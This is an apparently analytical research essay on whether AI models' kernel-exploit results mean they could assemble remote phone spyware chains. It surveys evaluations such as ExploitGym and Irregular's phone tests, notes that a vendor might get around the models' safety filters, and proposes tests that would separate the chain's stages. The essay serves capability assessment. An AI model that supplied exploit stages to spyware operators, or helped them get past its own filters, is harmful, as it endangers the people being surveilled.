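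The security company Irregular tests AI systems on physical phones. Its *FrontierCyber* describes tasks that start from the browser, an app without special permissions or an incoming text message. The goals include reading the owner's contacts and keeping access after a restart. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look.

Attacking phones is much closer to a spyware vendor's problem, but the published phone results don't include a kernel exploit. The phone example in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a zero-day that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular has also reported that a model combined several flaws on a phone to reach private information, but it hasn't said which parts of the phone those flaws were in.

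OpenAI tested a browser and a kernel separately. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build a browser chain that escaped the sandbox, but experts then noticed that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections. At their request, the model adapted the chain to the official release in another 12 hours. The kernel exploit started from an unprivileged account, which is roughly the access an attacker has on a computer after a browser chain. If both targets ran on the same system, the two exploits could form most of a remote chain. OpenAI has not said that the targets shared a system or that anyone tried to combine the exploits.

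(OpenAI's two accounts of the kernel test also differ. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model combined several flaws to become root, while the system card, published two days later, says it used one.)

Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview came closer to a joined chain. Anthropic reports that the model wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's, and separately wrote exploits to gain higher privileges on Linux. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a guide to Anthropic's documents, the model also built web pages that, when opened on fully updated computers, let it write to the kernel.

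That chain joins a browser stage to a kernel stage. It was a demonstration on computers rather than a scored test on phones, and the more work people did to join the stages, the less it proves about the model.

### From kernel exploits to spyware

An attacker could read these results optimistically, as showing that a model that can take over a kernel can also build the rest of a chain. The best argument for this is that the stages require much the same skill. In a renderer, a graphics library or a kernel driver, the exploit developer has to turn a memory error into controlled access and get around protections.

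The models' scores support this. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored far above the other models on *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks and also led on V8. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full code execution from 21 of 41 V8 flaws. One of its exploits worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the model also exploited 8 of 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

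Models can also carry out attacks with many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on simulated attacks of this kind. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded in 59% of attempts on a similar set of tasks from Irregular.

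But the browser scores mostly cover the first stage. The V8 and Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine on its own, so the models did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. GPT-6 Astra did escape a browser sandbox, but that result may not carry over to Android, where the recent escapes went through a particular chip's graphics library or the Android Runtime. A model that could escape Chrome's sandbox on a desktop would still have to find a separate escape for each family of phones.

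Irregular's results also give some reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's success against a hardened kernel, but the test conditions differed, since Irregular's environments had no access to the public internet, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened".

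AI systems may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. The tasks did not test phone spyware, which has its own ways of hiding, but the results suggest that a model can get much better at exploits without getting better at everything an operator needs.

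Kernel success is therefore good evidence that a model can also write a renderer exploit. It is weaker evidence that the model can escape the sandbox on a particular phone, get past Samsung's hypervisor or keep an implant running unnoticed. Nobody has published a test showing an AI system doing all of this on a phone, but few people have run such a test, so the lack of a published result is little evidence of whether current models could.

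### A kernel exploit with no way in

A sceptic could argue that kernel scores mean little because a kernel exploit alone cannot infect a phone. The strongest version of this argument is that a remote attacker also needs a renderer exploit, and usually a sandbox escape, that work on the same phones and in the same months as the kernel exploit. A model could solve every task in *ExploitGym*'s kernel section without making any progress on assembling that combination. In discussing their own results, Xiao and colleagues also note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources.

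These points are correct, but they show only that the model can't replace a whole vendor. Vendors already buy parts of their chains from brokers. A team with a renderer exploit, a sandbox escape, an implant and paying customers may be missing only a kernel exploit, perhaps because last month's update patched the bug its old one used. That team doesn't need the AI system to be able to build the other stages.

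The Windows test closely resembles this situation. The models received roughly what an attacker has on the day a patch comes out. Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost about $2,000 each in computing charges. A spyware vendor attacking Android's kernel would often have more information than an attacker on Windows, since Linux's source code is public, and would usually have more time, because kernel fixes take months to reach many phones.

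The value of this help depends on what the team lacked. A vendor with good kernel developers would save some time and could replace a lost exploit sooner. A group that has browser exploits but no kernel specialist would gain more. The attackers in Mongolia, for example, took only Chrome's data, and a kernel exploit could have let them install full spyware. In attacks like the one on Ivan Bjelić's unlocked phone, the operators could already run programs and mainly lacked a kernel exploit.

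Restricted access to the models limits this for now. The *ExploitGym* and Windows results come from models with their safety filters switched off. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take a single action in 88.2% of *ExploitGym* tasks and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. A determined vendor might get around such filters or run a model on its own computers. The two such models in KEX-bench, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4, solved none of the 45 tasks without the example program, but newer ones may do better.

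An AI system can probably already supply a kernel stage, at least for some phones, to a team that has the other stages. It is still unknown whether it could build and operate the whole chain by itself.

### Tests that would separate the two

The simplest improvement would be to test a model on the same kernel flaws and the same phone from three starting points: a debugging shell, an installed app and a renderer that another exploit has just taken over. *ExploitGym* starts agents in a restricted process, but they can still run their own programs there. If a model did nearly as well from the renderer, its kernel scores would be much better evidence that it could join the stages of a chain. If it did much worse, the scores would mainly show what it can do on a server.

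A different test could give the model a working exploit for one phone and the software for an unfamiliar one, then allow a single attempt on the second phone. Shehada and Qian's results suggest that this would often succeed between Google's own phones. A Samsung phone would be a harder test because of its hypervisor.

Most of these tests measure whether a model can eventually produce an exploit, rather than whether the exploit works on a single attempt. In five further runs of KEX-bench with the example program, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks per run, and solved 21 at least once across the five runs. Developers can repeat a task until the model succeeds and keep that exploit, but it then has to work on the target's phone without failing that often. Testers should therefore also run the finished exploit on freshly restarted phones and count the crashes.

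Irregular already has most of what it needs to test the whole chain. It places markers on its phones to show how far an attack got, such as an app with a distinctive name that the browser should not be able to see. Results for each stage, from a web page to protected data, would show whether models usually fail in the renderer, at the sandbox or in the kernel.

Measuring what AI adds to an experienced team would require a separate experiment. Researchers could give several such teams the same renderer exploit and sandbox escape, let only some of them use an AI system, and time how long each takes to add a working kernel stage. They could then patch the kernel flaw and time how long each team takes to replace that stage. If the teams with AI finished much sooner, the sceptic's conclusion would be wrong, even if no model could complete the chain alone.
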